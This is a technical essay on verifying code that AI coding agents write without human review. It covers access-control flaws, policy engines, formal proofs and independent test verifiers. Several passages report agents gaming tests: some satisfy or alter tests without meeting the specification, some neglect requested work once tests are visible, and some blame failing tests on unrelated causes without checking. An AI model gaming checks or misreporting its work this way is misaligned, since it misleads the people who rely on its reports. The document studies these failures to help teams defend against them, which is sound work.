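A language model can mistake a line that resembles a check for a real one. The following function is a simplified Python version of a flaw in a business-intelligence platform. It deletes an access token, which other programs use to log in on a user's behalf:

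```python
def delete_token(user, token):
    described = {"id": token, "owner": user}
    if not may_delete(user, described):
        return Reply(403)
    tokens.delete(token)
    return Reply(200)
```

The function checks whether the user may delete the token, but it describes whoever makes the request as the token's owner. Bob can therefore delete Alice's token. When researchers showed the original code to a language model and asked for authorisation flaws, the model reported none.

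They found the flaw with FLINT, which Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Suspected Until Inspected*. In FLINT, the model lists the stored objects that a route uses and quotes the lines it identifies as restricting access to them. For each quoted line, a conventional program then traces where the compared values come from and verifies that a failed check ends the request and that every path to the object passes through the check. Here, nothing passed to `may_delete` came from the stored token, so the program rejects the check.

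FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working attack. They also compared several tools on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. The two coding agents in the table used the same language model as FLINT.

| Tool | Vulnerable versions reported | Repaired versions reported | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
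| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

The general coding agents did better on this measure, even though the researchers had developed FLINT while running it on the same code. FLINT's advantage is that its approval has a definite meaning. The researchers proved that FLINT never approves an access on the basis of the model's output alone. They then fed it 2,926 false claims about the code, and none caused FLINT to approve an access that the researchers knew was unguarded.

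The proof depends on five assumptions, one of which is that a permission function does what its name suggests. It also covers only the accesses that the model listed, so FLINT never examines a database write that the model missed. On five complete applications, FLINT approved 43% of the 786 request handlers and reported definite findings in 49%, many of which were harmless. A team could rely on the approvals to skip reviewing some routes, but it would still have to review the rest.

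### Enforcing the rule in one place

A service can also be designed so that its security doesn't depend on most of its code being correct. If one component decides who may read a document, an agent can add twenty routes without writing any ownership checks. The team then has to trust that component and know that every request passes through it.

One such component is a policy engine, a separate program or library that answers the question "may this user do this to this object?" Amazon's Cedar is an open-source example. Its policies are separate from the application's code, and rule 1 takes two lines:

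```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The principal is the user and the resource is the document. Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` policy matches it, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides any permission. But the service must call Cedar before acting. If an agent adds an export function that doesn't call Cedar, the policy has no effect on exports.

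The database can enforce the rule closer to the data. PostgreSQL has the row-level security that was missing at Moltbook:

```sql
ALTER TABLE documents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY owner_only ON documents
    USING (owner = current_setting('app.user'));
```

The database now hides every row whose owner is not the current user. Even the insecure version of `read` becomes safe, because the lookup finds nothing when Bob asks for Alice's lease, and the function returns 404. Exports and searches that query the table get the same protection. The service must still set `app.user` correctly for each request. If it reuses a database connection from Alice's request without changing `app.user`, Bob sees Alice's documents. PostgreSQL also exempts the table's owner from these policies by default, so they don't protect a service that connects under the owner's account.

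Another option is to put a guard in front of an application that nobody wants to modify. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes one that receives each request before the application does. It takes the user's identity from the login token or session, looks up the object's owner in the application's database, and refuses the request if the user has no right to the object. A language model also checks some replies for other users' data.

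BACGUARD blocked every attack in tests on six applications. On one of them, a conventional web firewall blocked 40% of the attacks and 25% of the legitimate requests. BACGUARD also let through all 1,732 requests in a larger test of legitimate traffic. The rule of three puts the rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.17%, and Ndebugre reports 0.22% from a slightly more cautious formula. Scripts generated that traffic, so the bound may not hold for real customers.

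The main test ran 150 trials, but these were only five attacks repeated 30 times each. The guard succeeded every time, which shows that it handles those five attacks consistently but is little evidence that it would stop a sixth. When Ndebugre tried to get around the guard, two methods worked. Doubling a slash in the web address made BACGUARD treat a private route as public. Sending the same parameter twice made the guard and the application read different values, much like the checkout that checked one tip and charged another. Ndebugre fixed both flaws, and 180 further attempts across the six applications failed.

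A guard can also have the wrong rule. In a test with shared documents, a simple rule that only owners have access blocked three of five legitimate requests, so BACGUARD also reads the tables that record sharing. When it runs without a language model, BACGUARD by default allows requests to routes it does not recognise. This avoids breaking harmless pages, but it gives no protection to a route that an agent has just added. A team that relies on a guard for unreviewed merges should have it refuse unknown routes.

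AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues on security grounds for keeping such decisions away from a language model. It advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor, because its behaviour is unpredictable and attackers can slip commands into the text it reads. The argument concerns agents that act on a company's systems, but it applies equally to an agent that writes access rules. If the agent can edit the policy as easily as the routes, central enforcement only moves the risk to a smaller file, though that file is short enough to check completely.

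### Proving a policy for every request

A proof can cover all requests because it reasons about the conditions in a policy instead of trying them one by one. Suppose the specification allows only the owner to read a document, but an agent has written the rule from the earlier coverage example, which also lets administrators read documents that are not archived. To find out whether the agent's policy is too generous, one looks for a request that it allows and the specification forbids:

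(owner or (administrator and not archived)) and not owner

This simplifies to "administrator and not archived and not owner". Such a request exists, for example when an administrator asks for Alice's current lease. If the agent removes the clause about administrators, the condition becomes

owner and not owner

This is a contradiction, so no request can satisfy it, however many users and documents there are. The two lines therefore prove that the corrected policy never allows a read that the specification forbids. Swapping the two policies and repeating the search would show whether the agent's policy refuses any read that the specification allows.

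Real policies are too long to simplify by hand. Cedar's compiler translates policies into logical formulas, and an automatic solver then either finds a request on which two policies differ or proves that there is none. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that its designers kept it simple enough for this translation to be exact. A developer who reorganises a set of policies can thus confirm that nobody's permissions have changed. In June 2025, AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced open-source tools for such comparisons.

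The result is only as reliable as Cedar itself. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon checked it. The team wrote a simplified model of Cedar in Lean, a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. They proved seven properties of the model, including that a request is denied unless some policy permits it and that the order of the policies makes no difference. While attempting the proofs, they found four faults in the component that checks policies for errors.

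But customers' requests go to a different program, which Amazon wrote in the language Rust, partly because few developers know Lean and Lean lacks useful libraries. The model has 1,673 lines and the Rust code has 15,693. Disselkoen and colleagues did not prove that the two agree. They considered verifying the Rust code directly, but judged that the available tools could not yet handle it. Instead, they run both programs on millions of random inputs every day and compare the answers. These comparisons, together with random tests of parts the model leaves out, uncovered another 21 faults.

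The link between the proof and the running program therefore rests on random testing, so the rule of three applies. A million matching answers would put the rate of disagreement below three in a million, but only for the kind of inputs the test generator produces. Policies and requests generated independently would mostly refer to users and documents that don't exist, so the tests would exercise little more than error messages. The team's main generator avoids this by first creating a set of data and then generating policies and requests that fit it.

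### Proofs of the wrong specification

A solver can compare an agent's policy with a specification only if somebody has written the specification in a form the solver can read. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this step too. The model turns each sentence of the requirements into a short logical condition, and a person or another model approves each one. The system then calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A model writes the policy, and the solver returns a counterexample whenever the policy breaks one of these limits.

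The researchers tested the system on 200 requirements for which they already had a correct policy. It completed 197, and the solver confirmed that all 197 policies satisfied their calculated limits. But only 178 matched the correct policy. The other 19, about 10%, provably satisfied limits that were wrong. In 17 of those cases, the limits required access that the correct policy denies.

The method was still much better than having the same model write policies directly, which produced 132 correct ones. Vatsa and colleagues did not test how well human reviewers would catch the mistakes. They also used requirements that state the rules more explicitly than most real documents do, so the error rate in practice could be higher.

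Proofs about whole programs raise the same problem. In the language Dafny, a programmer writes conditions next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that they hold for all inputs. An `ensures` clause states what must be true when a method finishes. Dafny's verifier would accept this version of `read`:

```dafny
method Read(user: string, doc: Document) returns (reply: Reply)
  ensures reply.status == 200 ==> reply.text == doc.text
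{
  reply := Reply(200, doc.text);
}
```

The clause requires a successful reply to contain the document's text, and the code does this for every user and every document. The clause does not mention the owner, so the verifier accepts code that sends Alice's lease to Bob. With a second clause, `ensures doc.owner != user ==> reply.text == ""`, the same code would fail verification.

Language models have become good at supplying the proofs. In the *DafnyBench* benchmark, models receive a program with its specification already written and restore the missing hints that Dafny needs to verify it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model solved about 89% of the problems, and all the tested models together solved about 96%.

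A verifier proves much less when the model also has to write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model solves a programming problem in Dafny and a compiler translates the solution into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, so the verifier had proved that they were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separately written specification. The example in the prompt had no such clause either, which probably explains much of the result.

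Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program without a link to a specification, but 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. They caution that some failures may come from the translation or the tests rather than from a weak specification. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed all of the further checks, which included running each specification on wrong answers to see whether it rejected them.

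A team can check a specification in the same way before relying on a proof. For `read`, the team would test it with a reply that sends Alice's lease to Bob. The Dafny specification above accepts that reply as long as it contains the full text, so the team can see that a rule is missing without looking at the code.

### Outside the proof

Even a correct policy protects a document only if the rest of the service uses the policy properly. Cedar, for example, answers questions about whatever user and document the service names, and it cannot tell whether the service has named the right ones. Each assumption of this kind needs its own test:

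| Assumption | How it could fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The service names the user who logged in | `read` passes on `request.sender` | Bob asks for Alice's lease and claims to be Alice |
| Every route asks the policy engine | An agent adds an export that does not | A denial test for every route in the running program |
| The stored owner is the rightful one | An administrator transfers a lease to herself | An administrator attempts the transfer and then a read |
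| The live database enforces its row rules | Somebody switches them off | Bob's query goes straight to a database with the live settings |

These tests do not have to try every combination of user and document, because the proof covers the decision itself. They should run again after each change, since a new route or setting can break an assumption even if the policy stays the same.

The third row also shows a limit of comparing policies request by request. The proof may be correct for the transfer and the read separately, even though together they give the administrator access to the lease. To rule that out, a proof has to cover sequences of requests and the changes they make to the data.

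Rule 2 is inherently about sequences of events. A proof that a payment never leads to two charges must describe retries, crashes, overlapping requests and the card company's behaviour, and the proof holds only if that description is accurate. If it assumes that the database groups all of a function's writes into one transaction, it will not apply to a live service in autocommit mode, which commits each write separately, so a crash can leave the data half-updated. A `UNIQUE` constraint needs fewer assumptions, but it covers only the database's records, not the card company's.

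## Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

A test is only as good as its expected result, and somebody has to choose that result. In an unreviewed merge, it is usually the agent that wrote the code. Sion and April give three reasons to treat such tests as weak evidence:

1. The agent stops working when the tests pass, so passing them becomes its target, and many faulty programs pass too.
2. An agent that misreads the specification may put the same misreading into the code and the tests, which then agree with each other.
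3. An agent may write a correct program but test only the behaviour it thought about. If a later change breaks something else, the tests still pass.

### Passing tests as the target

An agent that works towards the tests it can see will probably do better on them than on tests it cannot see. The evaluation gap measures the difference:

evaluation gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Sion and April count a program as passing only if it passes every test in a suite. If 90 of 100 programs pass the visible suite and 70 pass the hidden one, the gap is 20 percentage points. Other researchers use the share of individual tests passed. Either way, both suites must be based on the same specification, because hidden tests with extra requirements would produce a gap even for a perfect agent.

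*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programs that agents had to build from a specification. The programs range from a parser, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may do all three in one query. The reference version of each program passes both suites.

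Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its search for better versions. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines.

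Giving the agents more time or showing them harder tests did not reliably close the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database but grew by 25 points for a C compiler.

The researchers call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The term fits only some of the cases. Agents have sometimes satisfied or altered tests without meeting the specification, but the researchers found few deliberate exploits when they inspected programs by hand. Far more often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others.

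A gap can also have causes unrelated to the agent's target. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists harder hidden cases, differences in scoring and random noise among them. It therefore compares the agents' gap with that of a good reference design on the same cases. On a task about multi-storey concrete buildings, the agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases. SpecBench's reference programs have no gap, which shows that a program can pass the hidden tests, but those tests may still be harder than the visible ones.

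Hidden tests can also check for behavior that the specification doesn't require. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined benchmarks in which agents repair reported problems in real repositories. Two language models flagged tasks whose tests seemed to go beyond the written request, and another model loosened those tests. Of the agents' repairs that had failed only those tests, 61% then passed. When tests were loosened anyway on tasks that neither model had flagged, only 29% of such repairs passed.

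Giving agents the same task with and without access to tests is a better way to see whether the tests become a target. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild a data table component for web pages as a reusable library. In 6 of the 18 runs, they had no access to the researchers' 222 tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see which failed, but could not read them.

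Without access to the tests, the programs passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, 11 of the 12 programs passed 221 or 222, and the twelfth, whose agent never ran the tests, passed 161. But in 7 of the 11, parts of the requested library were missing or unused. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access and none in its six runs with access. Access to the tests improved the behaviour they checked, but it also drew effort away from everything else the agents had been asked to deliver.

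People can make a similar mistake when they choose the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous human supervision, using an established collection of more than 900 test programs as a guide, and the compiler passed them all. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on SpecBench, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The collection had no tests for whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The equivalent for the documents service is a suite in which Alice reads her own documents and nobody makes a forbidden request.

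### One misreading in the code and the tests

Suppose the documents service's specification states that a login lasts an hour. The agent takes this to mean an hour without activity, so a login in constant use never expires. It writes two tests. In the first, Alice does nothing for 61 minutes and the service refuses her next request. In the second, she makes a request every ten minutes and can still read her lease after 90 minutes. Both tests pass and together they cover the code, but the second is a false oracle because it would fail if the code correctly ended the login after an hour.

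Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of writing tests in the same conversation as the code. Five language models wrote solutions to short Python tasks, and the researchers kept only the faulty ones. Each model then wrote tests either in the conversation where it had written the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description.

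The drop in fault detection mentioned earlier was from 25% in the new conversation to about 14% in the continued one. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference, and the number of tests did not explain it. In related experiments, models that were shown the faulty code and asked to reason step by step or check their own tests still found fewer faults than they did from the description alone. Adding the description to the code barely helped, perhaps because models tend to assume that existing code works as intended.

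Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers chose those faults because they were hard to find, and most of the models were small or fairly old. A model that starts afresh can still misread the same sentence.

Newer agents have similar trouble in real repositories. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 73 tasks that each involved building a feature and then extending it in stages. Nobody told the agents whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. The table compares stages in which the agent's last run of its own tests passed with stages in which that run failed.

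| Agent's model | Passed hidden tests of the new behaviour after own tests passed | After own tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| All ten agents | 52.7% | 45.2% |

The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of the stages, but whether they passed predicted the code's correctness little better than chance. For Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, the code was about as likely to be right when the tests failed as when they passed. Failing tests were uninformative partly because some had nothing to do with the new feature. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or older, but it confirmed this on the original code in only 23 of those 321.

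Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages in which the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's own tests had passed and had touched every requirement. None of the faults had carried over from a failed previous stage. The agent had used wrong logic or misread the specification in 54.4% of these stages, and had missed a case or implemented only part of the requirement in another 24.3%. The larger category does not separate misreadings from ordinary programming errors, so the frequency of misreadings shared by the code and the tests is unknown. Unfair hidden tests are unlikely to explain the failures, because in a sample of 60 such stages, every expectation that the code failed to meet was stated in the specifications or followed from them or from the existing code.

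Faults that the agent's tests miss also accumulate. The agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. A team that merges successive unreviewed changes from the same agent therefore cannot rely on it to catch its earlier mistakes.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

An agent may write tests for its own use rather than as evidence for others. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied how six models repaired 500 reported problems in Python projects. The models' test files contained more print statements than assertions. Printing a value helps an agent understand a program but cannot make a test fail. When the researchers told four of the models to write more or fewer test files, the number of solved problems changed by at most 13 out of 500.

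Sion and April designed *Who Verifies the Builder?* to find out what an agent's own tests miss and whether an independent verifier would do better. They used three small services: the documents and payments service, a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. AI models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the last two, so the results would not depend entirely on faults the researchers had designed. The three services had 46 seeded faults in total, each a single small edit to a correct reference program. Every faulty version passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test.

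The experiment had four steps, which the researchers repeated five times for each service:

1. A builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests.
2. A verifier, the same model in a fresh conversation, received the specification but not the program, and wrote tests from it.
3. The verifier then read the builder's program and added more tests, including some for mutants that its first tests had not killed. It could not change the program or its earlier tests.
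4. The researchers ran both sets of tests on the seeded faults. They ignored any test that failed on the correct reference program.

They also tried each phase of verification alone, and both phases with a verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5.

| Source of the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average share of faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
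| Verifier, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Verifier, specification and program together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Verifier, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Verifier from another provider, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The researchers preregistered the comparison between the builder and the two-phase verifier. The verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, the builder detected one more often, and they tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006). The verifier's advantage is therefore based on only the 12 faults where their detection rates differed. In the two services that other models had written, the verifier detected seven faults more often and the builder none, but all seven were in the booking service.

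Two faults in the documents service show what the builder overlooked. One tied idempotency keys to the login session instead of the user, so a customer who signed in again before retrying a payment could pay twice. The other did the same to page cursors. A cursor is a marker that the service sends with one page of a list so that the app can request the next page. If the cursor belongs to the session, Alice loses her place when she signs in again. A test for this fault is short:

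```python
def test_cursor_survives_new_login():
    first = service.list(user="alice")
    service.sign_out(user="alice")
    service.sign_in(user="alice")
    second = service.list(user="alice", cursor=first.next)
    assert second.status == 200
    assert first.documents + second.documents == alices_documents
```

The test assumes that Alice has exactly two pages of documents. In every run, the builder's program tied both keys and cursors to the user, as the specification required, but the builder's tests never checked either. Over five runs with two faults each, the builder's tests detected the faults 0 times out of 10 and the verifier's tests 6 times out of 10. The missing tests do no harm when the code is merged, but if another agent later edits the payment code so that customers can pay twice, the suite will still pass.

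The experiment could not test the other two reasons for distrust. All 15 of the builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test, so the evaluation gap was zero. Because the seeded faults were edits to the reference program, they could not show whether the builder's tests would repeat the builder's own misunderstandings. An earlier pilot on 20 short tasks produced a gap, but it came from a single program, which failed because a hidden test required behaviour that the specification left open.

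The results probably differ from those of SpecBench and FeatureArc because the services were small and their specifications described the difficult cases precisely. A team with a short, exact specification has less reason to worry that the agent will misread it, but still cannot assume that the agent tested everything it got right.

### Correct programs that the tests block

A team could require a program to pass all of the verifier's tests before merging it. Every program in the experiment was correct, so Sion and April could count this rule's false alarms but could not measure how often it would stop a faulty program. The two-phase verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs, while the builder's own tests blocked none.

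Six of these 14 blocks were due only to a defect in the harness, the researchers' program for running the tests. It called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed an argument crashed regardless of which program it was testing. Of the 323 verifier tests the researchers had counted as invalid, 282 failed for this reason. The builder pointed out the cause in reply to a report that its program was faulty.

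When the researchers ran these tests properly, the verifier's tests still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. Genuine false oracles made up only 0.7% of this verifier's tests and at most 2.3% for any verifier in the study, but one is enough to block a merge. If a suite has 100 tests and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being a false oracle, the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

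Even after the researchers discarded every test that failed on the reference program, two blocks remained, both on the documents service. They came from tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters a computer cannot encode. The specification doesn't define whether such passwords are valid, but the reference program accepted them, so the tests were kept. A team merging new code usually has no reference program, so it would have to judge each disputed test against the specification.

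The false alarms did not make the programs worse. The builder could reject a complaint that contradicted the specification, and every final program was correct. The false alarms did use time and computing. The two-phase verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) for each program. On a payment service, a false alarm does much less harm than a double charge, provided that false alarms are rare enough for people to keep investigating them.

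### Verifiers that miss the same faults

The verifier from another provider detected no more faults on average than the builder's own tests. It did worse than the verifier that used the builder's model on 13 faults and better on none (p = 0.0005). This does not show that using a different provider is useless, because the study compared only one pair of models, and the other provider's verifier used little more than half as many tokens, so it may have been less capable or less thorough.

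A verifier from a second provider might catch more faults, because different verifiers could miss different ones. Suppose the builder's tests miss 15% of faults and the verifier's tests miss 5%. If the misses are independent, both sets of tests miss only 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of faults. If the verifier misses only faults that the builder also misses, both miss 5%. In the equipment-loan service, the builder and every verifier that used the same model missed the same fault, out of 15, in all five runs. The published comparison implies that the other provider's verifier also missed it every time.

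Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the same hope on human programmers in the 1980s. Some engineers had proposed running several independently written versions of a critical program and choosing each result by vote. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other.

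The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would be expected to do so about 126 times. Around half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested and corrected.

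In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 115. Programs from different companies and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs had drawn the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

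In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models' solutions to 224 problems. Solutions from the same model failed on the same tests more often than solutions from different models, though in both cases failures overlapped far more than chance would predict. Voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from the same model.

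These three studies examined programs rather than tests, but a tester who misunderstands a rule the same way the programmer did will accept the wrong result. It is therefore worth adding a second model to a capable verifier that runs in a fresh conversation, but replacing that verifier with a weaker one from another company can make verification worse overall. Teams should not multiply the miss rates as if the verifiers were independent.

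A verifier can also help by asking questions before anyone merges the code. Verifiers that worked from the specification first reported at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. On the documents service, the verifiers that used the builder's model asked about capitals outside the basic English alphabet in 7 of 10 such runs, and about empty idempotency keys in 8 of 10. Neither the builder nor the verifier that saw the program from the start ever raised either point. No agent asked whether an administrator may read other people's documents. Sion and April therefore want a person to approve a Verification Contract, which states what must be demonstrated, before an agent writes any code.

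## When changes can be merged without human review

A team that merges an agent's changes unread relies on an argument, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the documents service, the argument has five premises:

1. People wrote or approved the policy that the change must obey.
2. The assertions in the tests express that policy.
3. Somebody has shown that the assertions are strong.
4. The evidence is independent of the agent that wrote the change.
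5. The team knows what remains untested and can tolerate the harm if it is faulty.

If all five conditions hold, human review would probably add too little to justify the delay. If any of them is false, passing checks don't justify merging without review.

### How the premises can fail

An entry in the policy table is only a guess if an agent filled it in and nobody approved it. This could easily happen with the entry on whether administrators may delete a customer's document. The policy file's history should show who approved each entry.

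Somebody who has not seen the code can check whether the assertions express the policy by comparing the tests with the policy table. If a cell has no test, or its test expects a different result, the assertions don't express the policy for that cell.

The assertions are too weak if the tests still pass after a mutation removes or weakens an ownership check, or if a deliberately insecure change passes every check. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that his security team tries to get malicious changes past its new AI reviewers. People also have to approve a new reviewer's comments until they trust it.

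To keep the verifier independent of the builder, Sion and April adapt three conditions from an engineering standard on verification. The verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The builder's process must not start, configure or stop the verifier. Nobody may reward the verifier for letting changes through. The verifier sends the builder only counterexamples, such as a sequence of requests that leads to two charges, not the tests.

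Many organisations don't meet these conditions. In a survey sponsored by an AI code review vendor, 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

Even a verifier that meets the conditions may miss what the builder missed. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) counted 51 cases in which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29. A second review by Claude might also have caught some of these bugs, and a second provider's model added nothing in Sion and April's experiment. Still, paddo's count is a reason to doubt that a fresh conversation with the same model is always enough.

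The last premise fails if a fault turns up in an area that the team's list of untested behaviour doesn't mention. A team can tolerate more untested behaviour where a fault would do less harm. It may accept not knowing how a chart looks on an old phone, but it needs to know whether exports check that the user owns the data.

### The Verification Contract

Sion and April's Verification Contract lists the guarantees for each requirement and the evidence that each guarantee needs. A guarantee is a claim that a test could refute. An agent may draft the contract for a person to approve. The builder starts only after the approval, so it cannot adjust the claims to suit its program. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code, so people can still read it when they can no longer read every change.

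The entry for rule 1 contains the four claims described earlier, about sign-in, ownership, expired tokens and deleted documents. It requires three kinds of evidence:

- property tests that generate sequences of requests
- fuzzing of document identifiers, which means trying large numbers of unusual or malformed ones
- mutants of the authorisation checks, all of which the tests must kill

It also records an open question, whether an administrator may read all documents.

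For rule 2, Sion and April's excerpt gives only the requirement that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. A team could complete the entry like this:

```
Rule 2: retrying a payment never charges twice

Each payment has at most one charge, both in the database and on the card company's list, and a retry returns the result of the first attempt. Both guarantees still hold after a new login, after a crash, and when two retries overlap.

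Evidence
  a  generated sequences of payments, retries, logins and crashes
  b  two retries forced to overlap, with the live database settings
  c  mutants of the key's lookup and scope: all killed

Open question: how long does the service keep a key?
```

After verification, an assurance report gives each requirement a status: verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. In Sion and April's sample report, rule 1 is verified with no surviving mutants, but the report recommends blocking the change because a retried payment led to two transactions. The report has no overall score, since nobody yet has evidence for how to combine such different results into one number.

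The contract is still a proposal. In their experiment, Sion and April gave the verifiers the specification directly and produced no contracts or assurance reports. They also want a person to read the report and decide on the release, a step that an unreviewed merge skips. A team could justify skipping it if people had approved the contract's thresholds and accepted each "not verified" item in advance. Any new "not verified" item should stop the merge.

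A team can take some of the guarantees from a public standard. Version 5.0 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, published in 2025, requires documented rules on who may use each function and each item of data. The application must enforce those rules where users cannot tamper with them, so checks that run only in the browser are not enough. The team must still decide what the rules should be, such as whether administrators should be able to read documents.

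### From property to evidence

The table pairs each property from the previous sections with the evidence for it. The last column lists what the team would have to accept before merging without review.

| Property | Assertion | Proof that the assertion is strong | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner reads a document | Bob gets status 403 and no text, and Alice's identical request succeeds | Tests kill every mutant of the ownership checks, including one that trusts a forged sender | Kinds of user that the policy table omits |
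| Searches reveal nothing about hidden documents | Bob gets the same reply whatever Alice has stored | Tests kill a mutant that counts hidden matches | Differences in response time |
| Access ends when ownership changes | Alice can read the lease before the transfer but not after | Tests kill a mutant that never clears stored permissions | Downloads already in progress |
| A retry never charges twice | The database and the card company each list one charge | Tests kill mutants that tie the key to the login session or record it too late | Retries that reach different servers, and how the real card company behaves |
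| Simultaneous withdrawals lose no money | Balance plus payouts equals the money paid in | Tests kill a mutant without the row lock | Overlaps that the tests did not force |
| A migration preserves every amount | Each new amount in cents is 100 times the old amount | Tests kill a mutant that skips some records | Kinds of record missing from the test copy |

### Three kinds of change

Changes that cannot reach protected data are the best candidates for merging without review. An example is a correction to help pages that the team publishes separately from the service, on a server without access to the database. The team should confirm that the pages are isolated by checking how it builds and runs them, not by relying on the agent's description of the change. An "interface change" does not automatically qualify, because a script on the page where Alice reads her lease runs with her login and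 could send the lease text elsewhere.

Changes that add a route or a database query can expose every document if the agent leaves out one check. They can be merged without human review only if people approved the route's policy entries before the agent wrote the code and the denial tests come from those entries. It also helps if the database enforces ownership regardless of what the route does. SRLabs has stricter requirements for any change that touches authorisation, identity, payments or policy, asking for documented invariants, at least one negative test, and a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output.

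Refactoring, which reorganises code without intentionally changing its behaviour, may also touch protected data, but the old version serves as an unusually good test oracle. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends differential tests for large migrations, where the program should behave as before. These tests run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, so the expected results do not depend on the agent. The inputs need to include many forbidden requests, because ordinary traffic contains few. Any flaw in the old version will remain, but the comparison can reveal new ones.

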